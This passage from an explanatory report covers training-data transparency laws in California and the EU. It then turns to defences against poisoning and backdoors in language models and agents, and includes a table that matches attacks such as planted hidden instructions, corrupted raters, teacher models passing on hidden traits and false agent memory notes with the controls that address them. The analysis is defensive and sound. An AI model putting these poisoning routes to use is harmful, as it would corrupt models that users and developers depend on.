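According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), California's law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the training data for any generative AI system they have made available since January 2022. The summary must cover 12 topics. Popular AI notes that these include the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected them, how it cleaned them and whether it used synthetic data. The law doesn't require a searchable list of individual works. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through consumer-protection law.

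xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law asks only for factual information about a product, which helps people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. It says xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret that it would have to reveal. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, criticising xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. Jones Walker, a law firm, stresses that the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

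xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November. One of them also asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information would end, according to Popular AI, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in effect in the meantime. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working to comply.

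In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, using an official template. According to the law firm CMS, the rules for these models apply from 2 August 2025. Like California's law, the article requires disclosure but doesn't require developers to show that their data is free of poison.

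Articles 10 and 15(5) come closer to that, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 10 requires providers to manage data collection, document where the data came from, and make their datasets as free of errors as possible. Article 15(5) requires them, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components.

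Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. In general, a type of system already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The amendment also clarifies that products that meet the EU's general cybersecurity law can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as their official declarations cover them. Whether a declaration would cover a poisoned web corpus depends on what the manufacturer assessed.

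A company that builds a recruitment agent on another developer's model will have to address poisoning in its own system, but the developer's public summary may be too vague to help. The NSA suggests that customers ask model suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. This would help with poison already discovered, but not with undiscovered backdoors.

The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It gives developers and auditors common terms, but it doesn't certify any dataset. The NSA's guidance is more practical, though some of its advice fits language models poorly. For example, the NSA suggests adding clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but in Souly and colleagues' pretraining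 experiments, extra clean data did little to reduce the poison's effect. The NSA also treats sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack, but a dormant backdoor may cause no change.

### Which controls stop which attacks

The table compares the main attacks with the tools described here. "Signed records" includes signatures, manifests and records of processing steps. The last column lists other measures that may help, though none is a complete defence.

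| Attack | Hashes | Signed records | Proof of training data | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone buys an expired domain and replaces a listed image | Catch it if the publisher hashed the original | Protect the list of hashes | No help | Distributing stored copies |
| Someone makes a false edit just before a Wikipedia snapshot | No help | No help with an unsigned public edit | No help | Random copying order, delayed release |
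| Someone posts a hostile comment before the crawler arrives | No help | Show where and when the developer collected it | No help | Filtering, rewriting, fewer open sources |
| An insider or intruder alters stored data | Catch it if the hashes are out of reach | Show who signed each change | Little help | Access controls |
| A dataset's author includes bad demonstrations | No help | Identify the author | No help | Review, tests on small models |
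| A recorded agent session contains a hidden instruction | No help | Help trace it if they list every page the agent read | No help | Checking tool calls, discarding exposed sessions |
| A rater marks harmful answers as better | No help | Link the labels to the rater | No help | A second rater |
| A teacher model passes on a hidden trait | No help | Identify the teacher | No help | An unrelated teacher |
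| A developer trains on undeclared data | No help | Make a false declaration easier to punish | Catches large additions but may miss small ones | Attestation, inspection |
| Someone plants a false note in an agent's memory | Catch only later changes | Help find notes derived from it | No help | Restoring an earlier copy |

Signed records help in most of these cases, but usually after the event, by showing whom to question and which data to remove. They can also deter people who would face consequences if someone traced an attack to them. But an anonymous commenter or a foreign government that publishes propaganda openly has little to fear from being traced.

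### Training only on vouched-for sources

A stricter policy would be to train only on data from identified people or organisations that have agreed to take responsibility for it. This would stop most anonymous attacks, because an attacker would have to compromise an approved supplier or become one, which takes longer and leaves more evidence than posting comments. If something went wrong, the developer would know whom to contact and which files to withdraw. The NSA recommends using authoritative sources wherever possible, and advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

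For a large pretraining corpus, the loss of data would be severe. If Olmo 3's developers had given up Common Crawl and GitHub but kept every academic PDF, they would have had only about 830 billion tokens from their main sources, roughly a seventh of the original corpus. More licensed books and archives would replace some of the lost text, and synthetic text could replace some of the rest, but the model that wrote it would itself need vouched-for training data.

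The developer would also lose variety in its training data. Publishers that can sign contracts and manage signing keys are mostly large organisations, and they write mainly in widely spoken languages. Much practical knowledge about repairing old software or living with a rare illness comes from people posting on forums under pseudonyms. An agent trained without such text would probably be less useful to people whose problems institutions don't write about. It might also be less familiar with the careless or hostile text it will encounter when it starts browsing the web.

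Whoever approves the sources would gain considerable power over what models learn. Large publishers could charge high prices, as News Corp apparently does, and small developers might be unable to pay. Governments might press for official outlets to be included and critics excluded. State media would often meet the formal requirements easily, because they have known owners, stable archives and large budgets. Their text already affects models' answers. A short list would also make each approved source a more valuable target, especially if models treat a reliable source's false statements as true, as they did in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment.

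*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes a public trust, which might reduce the power of private publishers, though someone would still have to govern it. For web data, the NSA suggests relying on agreement between sites, for instance by accepting a picture's caption only if it appears on many of them. This makes poisoning harder without requiring a list of approved publishers, but it favours anyone who can copy text widely, such as state media and the Pravda network. Agreement is useful evidence only if the sites are independent, and checking that requires information about ownership and authorship, which web data usually lacks.

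Restricting sources is more practical in the later phases of training. A developer can realistically know who wrote 100,000 demonstrations or rated 40,000 pairs of answers, and in these phases a small number of bad examples can do a lot of damage. An operator can likewise limit who can write to an agent's memory without giving up much useful knowledge. These limits would still leave the pretraining corpus open to strangers, and Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor survived post-training on entirely clean data. A developer who wants the breadth of the web therefore has to accept some risk that signatures and hashes can't remove, and limit what the finished agent can do in case bad data has shaped its behaviour.
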